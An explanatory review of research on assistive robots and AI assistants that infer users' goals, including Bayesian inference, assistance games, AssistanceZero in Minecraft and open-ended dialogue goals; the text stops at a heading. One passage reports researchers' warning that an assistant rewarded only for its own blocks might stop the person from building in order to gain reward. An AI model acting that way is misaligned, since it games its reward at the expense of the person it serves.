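# Whether robots can infer human preferences when the user has no clear goal at the outset of a collaboration

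## What it means to help someone who has not settled on a goal

Assistive robots help people with everyday tasks such as cooking, eating or tidying a room. To do this, a robot needs some estimate of what the person wants. For more than a decade, researchers have worked on inferring this from people's movements and words, so that people don't have to spell out instructions. Most of this work assumes that the person has a definite goal when the task begins. But people often start cooking before they have picked a dish, or pick one and then abandon it, and it is much less clear how a robot can help them in these cases.

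### Four mornings in one kitchen

A woman might make her own breakfast, usually oatmeal, a yoghurt parfait or a smoothie, with a robot arm that can pass her things from the fridge and shelves. On Monday she has decided on oatmeal but doesn't tell the robot. On Tuesday she tells it she wants "something healthy". On Wednesday she starts a smoothie but, after peeling the banana, decides she would rather have a parfait. On Thursday she stands at the open fridge, not yet knowing what she wants.

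On Monday the goal is hidden, meaning that she has one but the robot does not know it. The robot could find out by asking one question. On Tuesday her request is vague, which could mean two things. She may be thinking of a smoothie and not have said so, in which case the goal is hidden again, or she may be happy with anything healthy, in which case the robot can simply choose. On Wednesday her preference changes. She wants something definite at each moment, but an estimate that was right at eight o'clock is wrong at five past. The robot may even cause the change. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) points out that carrying out a chore together can itself alter what a person prefers. On Thursday the goal is unformed, so the robot cannot infer it, however good its sensors.

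Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, mostly for writing, coding and design. They call a detail "underexpressed" when the user has an answer but has not conveyed it, and "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice would do. A detail is "indeterminate" when the user does care but will only find out which options she accepts when she encounters them. This draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that people can commit to an end and fill in the plan as they go. Ram and colleagues also found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment; a robot built that way would treat "maybe yoghurt?" and "yoghurt" as the same instruction.

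Asking people what they want can fail when they have not settled on a goal. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, rather than robots, with simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. These users could state a wish only after the model had raised it or shown an example of it. When instructed to help them discover what they wanted, the model Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that they could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Given the same instruction, the model Qwen offered concrete options, and its score on a creative writing task rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

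That experiment is limited because each simulated user had a complete tree of wishes from the start, even though it could not yet express them, so an experimenter could look up the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover their wishes, not how they construct them. A real person may not have a right answer in mind yet, especially if, as psychological evidence suggests, people construct many of their preferences while choosing.

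A *goal* is an end state that a person is trying to bring about, such as a finished parfait. A *preference* is what she favours among outcomes or ways of acting, and she can have one without having a goal. For example, someone who has not chosen a breakfast may still dislike cinnamon. A robot can therefore sometimes respect a person's preference when she has no goal, in this case by leaving the cinnamon in the cupboard.

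A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. People also have policies, meaning their habitual ways of doing things, and *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) treats the user's goal and the user's policy as separate unknowns. A robot may have identified the parfait as the goal without knowing whether the user will start with the fruit. The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible goals or preferences. An *explicit goal representation* is a separate, readable estimate of what the user wants, such as "parfait 0.67, smoothie 0.25, oatmeal 0.08", which the robot consults when it acts. A policy may work without one. A network trained on enough breakfasts might pass the granola after the yoghurt even though an engineer could not identify any part of the network as the guess "parfait".

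### Guessing the goal from what a person does

The standard method is Bayesian goal inference. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. When the person acts, it shifts probability towards the goals under which that action was likely:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

Here g is a goal, a is the action, and the sum runs over every goal on the list. The likelihood, P(a | g), is the probability of the action if g were the person's goal.

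Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1/3 each to oatmeal, parfait and smoothie. The woman then takes the yoghurt, which has a likelihood of 0.05 if she is making oatmeal, 0.40 for a parfait and 0.15 for a smoothie. Multiplying each likelihood by 1/3 gives 0.017, 0.133 and 0.050. Dividing these by their sum, 0.200, gives the updated probabilities of 0.08 for oatmeal, 0.67 for parfait and 0.25 for smoothie. The robot might now fetch the granola, or it might choose berries as a safer option because they go into both a parfait and a smoothie.

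Inferring a person's goal helps when they have one. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), a robot inferred its partner's next goal from ongoing motion and replanned in real time, and the team did better both on objective measures and in the participants' judgment. The method can be slow, though. According to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot that only watches can stay uncertain for much of the interaction, partly because many goals begin with the same few actions.

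A more serious problem than slowness is that the robot can become confident in a goal she doesn't have. Suppose that on Thursday she takes out the yoghurt only to see what there is. The robot does the same calculation as if she had a goal. Dividing by the total makes the three probabilities sum to one, so the robot always spreads its whole belief over three breakfasts, none of which she intends. If she next takes down the granola to read the label, an action with likelihoods of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02 under the three goals, the parfait's probability rises to 0.97. If she then puts the yoghurt back, which is unlikely under every goal (0.05, 0.02 and 0.05), it falls only to 0.92.

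Adding a fourth hypothesis, "not decided yet", changes this. All four hypotheses start with probability 1/4, and a person who is only browsing makes each of these moves with likelihood 0.20.

| What she does | Parfait, with only three goals listed | Parfait, with "not decided yet" added | "Not decided yet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Takes out the yoghurt | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
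| Takes down the granola | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Puts the yoghurt back | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

Even with the extra hypothesis, the robot takes time to recognise that she is browsing. The hypothesis becomes less probable when she reaches for the granola, because someone making a parfait would also follow yoghurt with granola. It helps once she does something that fits none of the breakfasts, but it makes the robot slower to commit on a morning when she does want a parfait. Somebody also has to supply the 0.20, and how people behave when they are making nothing in particular is harder to determine than how they make a parfait, which can be recorded.

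The formula above also treats one hypothesis as true throughout, so it has no step for moving probability from "not decided yet" to "smoothie" once she settles on a smoothie. Wednesday's change of mind raises the same problem. The guide robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) can detect that a pedestrian has switched destination midway and revise its probabilities, but it works from a complete list of possible goals.

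A robot can also misread a person when its set of possible preferences leaves out the one she has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observe that Bayesian methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body, but the robot can represent only the arm's distance from the table, not its distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants the arm to stay low.

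Their remedy looks at how much effort the push took. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in height, and compares it with the push she gave:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*_H‖²))

Here u_H is her push, u*_H is the gentlest push with the same effect, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. If she pushed almost straight down, the difference is small, β̂ is high, and the robot learns from the correction. If she pushed mostly sideways, β̂ is low, she probably wanted something else, and the robot barely changes its estimate. Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people deliberately correcting a robot arm that carried a cup, and β̂ was significantly higher when the correction concerned a feature in the robot's model.

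*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a blunter safeguard for robot arms that a person steers with a joystick. The robot never assigns any one goal a probability above 0.95. If the person's input points away from the motions for every goal on its list, the robot stops assisting and leaves her in full control. Eleven of 12 participants preferred the system to three alternatives, but it also revises its list of goals during the task, so their preference can't be attributed to the safeguard alone.

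Both remedies guard against confident help with the wrong thing. But neither distinguishes a person who wants something that is not on the list from a person who does not yet want anything in particular. The first needs the robot to stay out of her way, while the second might welcome being shown what is available, such as the food in the fridge.

### The assistance game

The same gap runs through the main formal model of a helpful robot. An *assistance game* is a model in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows at first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the shared reward as

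R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. The robot earns exactly what she earns, so it has a reason to find out θ, and she has a reason to make θ easy to find out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The weight she puts on paperclips is θ, which lies between 0 and 1, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. Her two items matter less for their own value than for what they tell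 the robot about θ. They prove that the human's best policy generally differs from what she would do alone, because it can be worth giving up a little reward to convey more information.

They also prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choice depends only on the state of the world and its belief about θ, so it can discard everything else it has observed. The result doesn't specify how the robot must store this information, and a trained network might encode it in numbers that nobody can interpret.

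The standard form of the game assumes that θ exists before the first move and stays fixed. In the definition, Θ is a set of "possible static reward parameters, only observed by" the human. Both assumptions hold on Monday, but on Wednesday θ does not stay fixed, and on Thursday it does not exist before the first move. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard game on similar grounds and lets the set of goals change during a conversation.

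The standard game still doesn't fit the woman if θ stands for her tastes instead of a particular dish. She has tastes even on Thursday, and a robot that knew them could rule out many breakfasts. But the game also assumes that she observes all of θ before she acts. If she knew her tastes that completely, she could immediately work out which breakfast she would like best, but she can't do that while she stands at the fridge.

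### Robot arms with a short list of goals

These assumptions are easier to understand given the history of the methods. Machines that correct an operator's clumsy commands go back at least to 1963, when Goertz described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from imprecise input. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) expressed many such schemes in one formula. The arm carries out (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's command, P is the robot's prediction of what the user wants, and α is the robot's share of control. To make the prediction, the robot compares the path so far with the best path to each object. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to the bottle, the bottle is probably not the goal.

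They tested this with eight users and two objects on a table, and in every trial the experimenters told the user which object to grasp. A task took about 28 seconds on average. Tasks in which the robot predicted wrongly took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which it predicted correctly. They estimated that assistance that takes control early is more efficient overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This suggests that confident help would work poorly for users who have not settled on a goal, because there is no goal yet for the robot to predict correctly.

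*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that a robot that waits until it is sure of the user's goal may wait for most of the task. In the paper's feeding experiment, people steered a fork towards one of three bites of food. A method that predicted the goal before helping took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. The paper's own method takes every possible goal into account. For each possible movement, the robot estimates how much work would remain under each goal, weights those estimates by the goals' probabilities, and moves in the direction that lowers the average. When the three bites are equally likely, it turns the fork the right way and moves it closer to all of them.

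The robot updates its belief about the user's goal only from the user's commands and ignores the motion it adds itself. Otherwise it would drift towards a likely goal, count the drift as evidence, and become more and more confident in its own guess.

People reached their goals faster with this system. In a simpler task with three objects to grasp, ten participants were quicker but felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". On the harder feeding task, users preferred the system to the predict-first method. Moving towards every option at once seems useful for an undecided diner too, but the experiment didn't test this. Javdani and colleagues assumed a fixed goal, and in the trials where people steered, they had participants name their bite aloud beforehand so that the experimenters could tell a success from a failure. This sensible procedure also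 excluded anyone without a goal from the data.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that earlier assistance games, including this work on robot arms, had around ten or fewer possible values of θ. With so few, a robot can keep a probability for each and check them all before every move. But a kitchen offers far more than ten possible breakfasts, and on some mornings the person in it hasn't chosen one. Can a robot still track what she wants, and must it represent her goal explicitly to do so?

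## A Minecraft assistant that must work out what is being built

Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem in Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. Their assistant is a program that plays alongside a person, not a physical robot. The person has a particular house to build, and the assistant has to help without any description of it. The robot arm could keep a separate probability for each of its three bites of food, but this assistant can't do the same for houses because there are more than 10^400 possible ones.

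### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step the person and the assistant can each do nothing, move, place a block or break one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a block type, so there are over 20,000 actions, although players can reach only nearby cells and most actions are impossible at any given moment.

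In this assistance game, what the human wants (θ) is the finished house, written as a grid of blocks. The shared reward for a step is the amount by which it brings the structure closer to that house:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The distance d(s, θ) is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure s into the house, and s′ is the structure after both players have acted. Placing a correct block therefore earns +1, placing a block where the house has only air earns −1, and placing the wrong type of block where the house has a block earns 0.

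Laidlaw and colleagues gave both players an unlimited supply of blocks. This made the assistant's job harder, because if players had to collect materials, it could be useful just by fetching them. Some tasks still require little knowledge of the house, such as helping to dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding decorations requires much more specific information.

The houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier dataset whose makers asked people to build any house they liked. Many of them probably started without a clear goal and worked out the design as they went along. But the game uses only the finished houses, so whoever builds one now starts with a complete plan.

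### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high reward. Laidlaw and colleagues first used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm of this kind. PPO easily learned to build a target house when it could observe the target. When the target was hidden and PPO had to assist a simulated user, it learned to build little or nothing.

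The reward explains much of this. Suppose an action earns 1 if it is correct, with probability p, and −1 otherwise. Its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is below the 0 earned by doing nothing whenever p is less than one half. Early in training the assistant's guesses are usually wrong, so it most readily learns to leave the blocks alone. It then places few blocks and has little chance to learn anything better.

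The reward is also noisy. Both players share it, so it also depends on the simulated user's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO failed because it had to use this noisy reward to learn both what the house looks like and how to act on that knowledge at the same time.

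The researchers tried more than 20 versions of PPO. In one, the assistant earned reward only for its own blocks, which reduced the noise, but it still built just 3.5% of the house. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself. Adding an extra training signal for choosing the right block type raised the figure to 7.2%, the best PPO achieved.

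### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one, so it requires the state and reward that follow each move. The rules of chess supply both. In the building game, the next state depends partly on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant can't observe, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

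Its network takes in the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- a policy, which gives a probability for each action that the assistant could take
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal grid, which gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action.

The goal grid is an explicit goal representation. It makes so many houses manageable because it needs only 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 cells. But it can't record which blocks go together. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the grid can only give each cell a 50% chance of each material.

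This loss matters less than it might seem, because the reward for placing a block depends only on the cell where it goes. Suppose the grid gives an empty cell a 0.7 chance of being stone in the finished house, 0.1 of being wood and 0.2 of staying empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.5, so the stone is worth placing even though the assistant isn't sure it belongs there.

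Before it acts, the assistant runs a number of short simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it picks the action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history, Q(h, a) is the average return from action a in the simulations so far, and π(a | h) is the probability that the policy output assigns to a. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from h, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c is a constant. An action scores well if its average return is high, or if the policy output assigns it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

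The assistant then draws a likely human action from its prediction, works out how the two actions would change the blocks, and uses the goal grid to estimate the reward. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value output estimates the reward that would follow, and the assistant updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it favours the actions it tried most often.

When AssistanceZero judges a block placed by the person, it uses the goal grid as it would look after that move, because the move is evidence about the house. It judges its own block using the grid from before the move, since its own action gives it no new information about what the person wants. The robot arms of Javdani and colleagues similarly ignored their own motion when inferring the user's goal.

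For training, AssistanceZero plays 256 games in parallel with a simulated user, running 100 simulations for each action. After every 64 steps it pauses the games and adjusts the network. The policy output moves towards the choices that the search made, and the value output towards the rewards that followed. The other two outputs learn to give higher probability to the real house and to the action that the simulated user really took. For the goal grid, the error that training reduces is

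−log p(θ | h)

which is large when the network gave the real house a low probability. The games then resume with the improved network, and the cycle repeats 500 times. Better predictions make the search more accurate, and the policy output learns to make the same choices without searching.

The goal grid tended to overfit to the most recently encountered houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. The network also needs layers that carry information from one step to the next. Without them, the assistant contributed nothing, presumably because it could no longer combine clues from different points in the game.

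### The simulated builder

Training takes about eight million steps, far too many for people to play, so the assistant practises with a simulated user. It might then learn habits that don't suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated users and compared them.

Two of them, PPO and AlphaZero, were trained only to maximize the reward. They learned to build houses alone and built them much faster than people. Three others imitated people. To train them, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping, and taught networks to predict each person's next action. The networks predicted well but built slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated over a game.

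The last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. It runs a tree search that starts from the imitation network's suggestions, so it favours actions that make progress and that a person might plausibly take. The table compares the main types, using the imitation networks trained on all 18 games.

| Simulated user | Error in predicting people's actions | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
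|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

Imitation with planning is nearly as accurate as imitation alone and builds at close to a human pace. The pace is partly by design, since Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted how closely the search follows the imitation network until the pace was similar to a human's. A better reason for choosing it came from training an assistant with each of the eight simulated users and then pairing it with all the others. The assistants trained with imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained with the reward-pursuing users did worst.

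Later work on chat assistants also found that the choice of simulated user matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same language model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. A copy trained with a language model playing the user won 51% of its comparisons with the original, no better than chance. A copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. However, both simulators received a fixed intent at the start of each conversation, so although the fine-tuned one may write more like a real person, it doesn't simulate a user who starts without a clear goal.

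### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that were not in their training data. An initial comparison used an imitation network as the simulated user. A later one compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation, and its simulated user combined imitation with planning. "Human actions" counts only blocks the simulated user placed or broke.

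| Simulated user | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, before tuning | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero, no search when acting | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
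| Imitation with planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house with either simulated user. It reduced the user's work by 21% in one comparison and 27% in the other.

The pretrained assistant works like code autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action without being shown the target house, and it builds only when confident in its prediction. The fine-tuned assistant started from the same network, then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped people in the recorded games, a step that resembles an early stage of chatbot training.

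There were only nine such games to copy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them, but an assistant trained on thousands of expert games might do much better than 3%. They left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers. Most of an assistant's actions in the game are movements, and a person would struggle to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

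### Sixteen people and their corrections

In the study with real people, each of the 16 participants had a different house and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the fine-tuned assistant and once with an experienced human player. Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order to balance out the effect of practice, and didn't tell participants anything about the assistant they were playing with.

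Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The expert had no more information about the house than the programs did, so the expert's higher rating reflects greater skill at helping.

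Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In an example on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. Nobody programmed this response. People rarely break a block that belongs in their house, so the network has probably learned that when a person breaks a block, that cell and the cells beside it along the top of the wall should be empty.

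Whether a correction works depends on how the assistant interprets it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can calculate its belief exactly and still be impossible to correct. In their example, two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one block, and then the robot will add another. She may want both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. As in the Minecraft game, a correct block scores +1 and an incorrect one scores −1.

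Suppose that she wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives this only a probability b of 0.2. She places her block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half of the time, since the order of the blocks doesn't matter. Its new probability is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b) = 0.33

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not have helped her either, because the robot would then have added a block at the side. The robot does better if it assumes she chooses her move to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants both blocks there.

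Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can solve their game exactly, because the person has a different signal for each goal and loses nothing by giving it, so the robot can identify her goal from a single move. AssistanceZero learns what people's actions mean by practising with a simulated user, and the planning part of that user chooses actions as though the assistant will do nothing. The simulated user therefore doesn't deliberately signal its goal, except through any signalling habits that the imitation network picked up from the recordings. If real people do signal their goals, the assistant may infer less from their actions than it could.

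The wall example also suggests that the assistant might cope with some changes of mind. A person who wanted walls four blocks high and then decided on three would break the same block as someone correcting a mistake, and in both cases the assistant should lower the rest of the wall. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test this. The house never changed during a training game, so training didn't reward the network for treating old evidence about it as out of date.

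### Whether the assistant consults its estimate of the house

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the tree search after training. It completed 80.2% of the house without the search and 79.8% with it, a difference well within the margin of error, and the simulated user took 158 actions either way. Without the search, the assistant follows its policy output and doesn't use the goal grid or its prediction of the person's next action. It therefore needed an explicit estimate of the goal to learn the way it did, but once trained it could act just as well without using one.

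The assistant may well still be working from a guess about the house, though not from the goal grid, which is the readable version of that guess. All four outputs share a network, and the policy and the goal grid each add only two small layers to it. Training the goal grid pushes the shared part of the network to encode what the house looks like, and the policy can use that information directly. The policy also learned by copying a search that did use the grid.

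The search that was switched off was also short, at 20 simulations per action in testing compared with 100 in training. Twenty was about as many as the assistant could run at the speed of the game. A longer search might have improved on the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training PPO's network to predict the house as an extra task, and the share of the building done by the best version of PPO fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO had no way to plan with its prediction. This suggests that AssistanceZero benefited from using the predicted house to find good actions during training, and that learning to predict the house would not have been enough. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two algorithms differ in other ways. For instance, the best version of PPO had no memory of earlier steps.

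A more direct test would be to train a new network to copy the finished policy, with no goal grid, and then check whether the shared layers still contain an estimate of the house. If they did, the policy would have needed that estimate even without being trained to produce one. Laidlaw and colleagues report no such test.

An engineer may still want to keep the goal grid. If the assistant starts building a tower in the wrong place, the grid might show that the assistant predicted a tower there. But once the policy acts alone, the grid may not match whatever prediction underlies the policy's actions.

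### A house on display from the start

Participants in the study could view the house they had to build as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. They could also choose to show only the blocks they could place next, or hide the blueprint altogether. Before they worked with their first assistant, they had already built the house once for practice. Participants therefore had a clear goal throughout, although it was hidden from the assistant.

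The experiment would be hard to run without a finished house as the goal, because no block could then be counted as correct. The reward depends on θ at every step, and so does the training of the goal grid. If a user had no design in mind, the trained network would still fill in the grid, probably with something like a typical house that fits the blocks placed so far. The user might welcome this as a suggestion, or might end up with a house that the assistant had in effect chosen. The study can't show which, because no participant was free to adopt the assistant's ideas.

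More recent work often keeps the same design. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask questions before it writes a prompt for an image generator. They removed details from complete image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. In 456 sessions, 76 people then matched target images better while answering fewer questions. But each person had a reference image to reproduce, which served the same purpose as the blueprint. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, a company announcement, describes a public version of the Minecraft assistant that retrains on players' own games. The announcement also assumes that the player knows the goal, and it gives no results.

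The simulated users of Kim and colleagues come closer to an unformed goal, but once they have discovered a wish they never abandon it.

Theoretical work has made some progress on goals that change. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, note that AssistanceZero performs well in practice but has not been proven to play optimally. They study a game of many rounds in which the human's preference can change from one round to the next. If both players follow the paper's algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. They also prove, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

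The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is settled before the game begins. When preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist. The result could therefore cover a woman who stops wanting smoothies for reasons unrelated to the robot, but not one who stops wanting them because of what the robot passed her. She must also know her current preference at the start of every round, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who is still working out what she wants. Nobody could apply the algorithms directly to the Minecraft game, because their running time grows with the number of possible preferences, and the game has 10^400 possible houses.

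AssistanceZero's method depends on a house being a grid, in which each cell has a short list of possible contents and the value of a block depends on one cell. A goal like "something healthy" has no obvious grid. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals that people express in ordinary language. In their system, a language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The system uses this list to decide whether to act or ask a question.

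In household planning tests with simulated users, the system satisfied 56–59% of their preferences. A language model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An explicit estimate that the assistant consults while acting may therefore be more useful here than it was in Minecraft, although the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the estimate alone.

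## An assistant that keeps a changing list of goals in words

An assistant can write down a wish such as "something healthy" as a phrase, even though it doesn't fit into a grid like the one in Minecraft. It can then add phrases as the person explains herself and cross some out when she changes her mind. Ma and colleagues, who criticised the standard assistance game for assuming fixed preferences, built an assistant that keeps such a list. They call their version of the game an *open-universe assistance game* because nobody has to state beforehand which goals are possible. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was also the first author of the paper that defined the standard game.

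### From one fixed θ to a set of goals

The open-universe game replaces the standard game's fixed θ with a set of goals, G_t, where t is the current point in the interaction. Each goal is a phrase in ordinary language. The set can grow, shrink or change, and the shared reward counts how many of the current goals the situation s satisfies:

R(s, G_t) = Σ 1[s satisfies g]

The sum runs over every goal g in G_t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

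Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant to "buy cake ingredients", which is the only goal in the set. When the assistant asks what kind of cake, she says she wants a vanilla cake for 12, so the set becomes "vanilla cake" and "enough for 12". The assistant fills the basket with enough flour, sugar, eggs, vanilla and butter for 12, which satisfies both goals and earns 2 points. Then she adds "no dairy". The basket still earns 2, but the assistant can now earn 3 by replacing the butter with oil.

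The set of goals changes in the same way whether the user has just learned that a guest avoids dairy or knew all along and forgot to say so. The assistant should do the same thing in both cases, even though her preference changed in the first and was hidden in the second. The game can also represent a user with no goal, by leaving the set empty. No action then earns any reward, so the assistant's only reason to act is that she may add goals later.

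The drawback of simply counting satisfied goals is that every goal matters equally. A buttery cake for 12 and a dairy-free cake for six each satisfy two of the three goals, but only the buttery cake could make a guest ill.

### How the assistant proposes, ranks and acts

The assistant can't observe G_t, so it has to guess. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), keeps several candidate sets of goals and revises them as the conversation goes on. It needs no training data of its own because it prompts a language model to do each step.

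The model first reads the conversation and proposes a few new sets of up to eight goals each. The goals can be vague or specific, and some may be guesses at things the user hasn't mentioned, such as candles for a birthday cake. Another prompt then removes sets that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe. One placeholder always stays on the list to represent any goals the other sets leave out.

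GOOD ranks the remaining sets by having the model compare two at a time and pick the one that better represents what the person wants. The preferred set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If the model rates them equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates them equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

Suppose there are five candidate sets, and "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy" beats three of the others and loses to one. It has 6 win points and 2 loss points. GOOD uses these as the parameters α and β of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate:

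mean = α / (α + β) = 6/8 = 0.75

variance = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)) = 12/576 ≈ 0.02

GOOD treats a set as certain enough to act on only if its mean is above one threshold and its variance is below another. For example, this set passes with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.03. A set with 3 win points and 1 loss point has the same mean but fails because its variance is about 0.04. The mean threshold filters out sets that usually lose, and the variance threshold filters out sets whose record is too short to trust. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved as they lowered the variance threshold, while a middle setting worked best for the mean.

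Finally, the model chooses an action based on the conversation, the sets that passed and the sets that didn't. It can put oil in the basket because a set that passed calls for it, ask about a set that is still uncertain, or check whether the person is happy with the result.

The variance depends partly on how many candidate sets are compared, so it doesn't measure how sure the person is. With 17 candidate sets instead of five, a set that won 12 comparisons and lost four would still have a mean of 0.75, but its variance would fall to about 0.006, even if she had said nothing more. "Vanilla, maybe" could also produce the same winner in every comparison as "vanilla", so GOOD may not distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one.

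The scores do have an advantage over the probabilities in the breakfast example because they don't have to sum to one. If nothing on the list fits, every set can score lower than the placeholder, and the assistant can go back to talking.

### A hypothesis for "no goal given"

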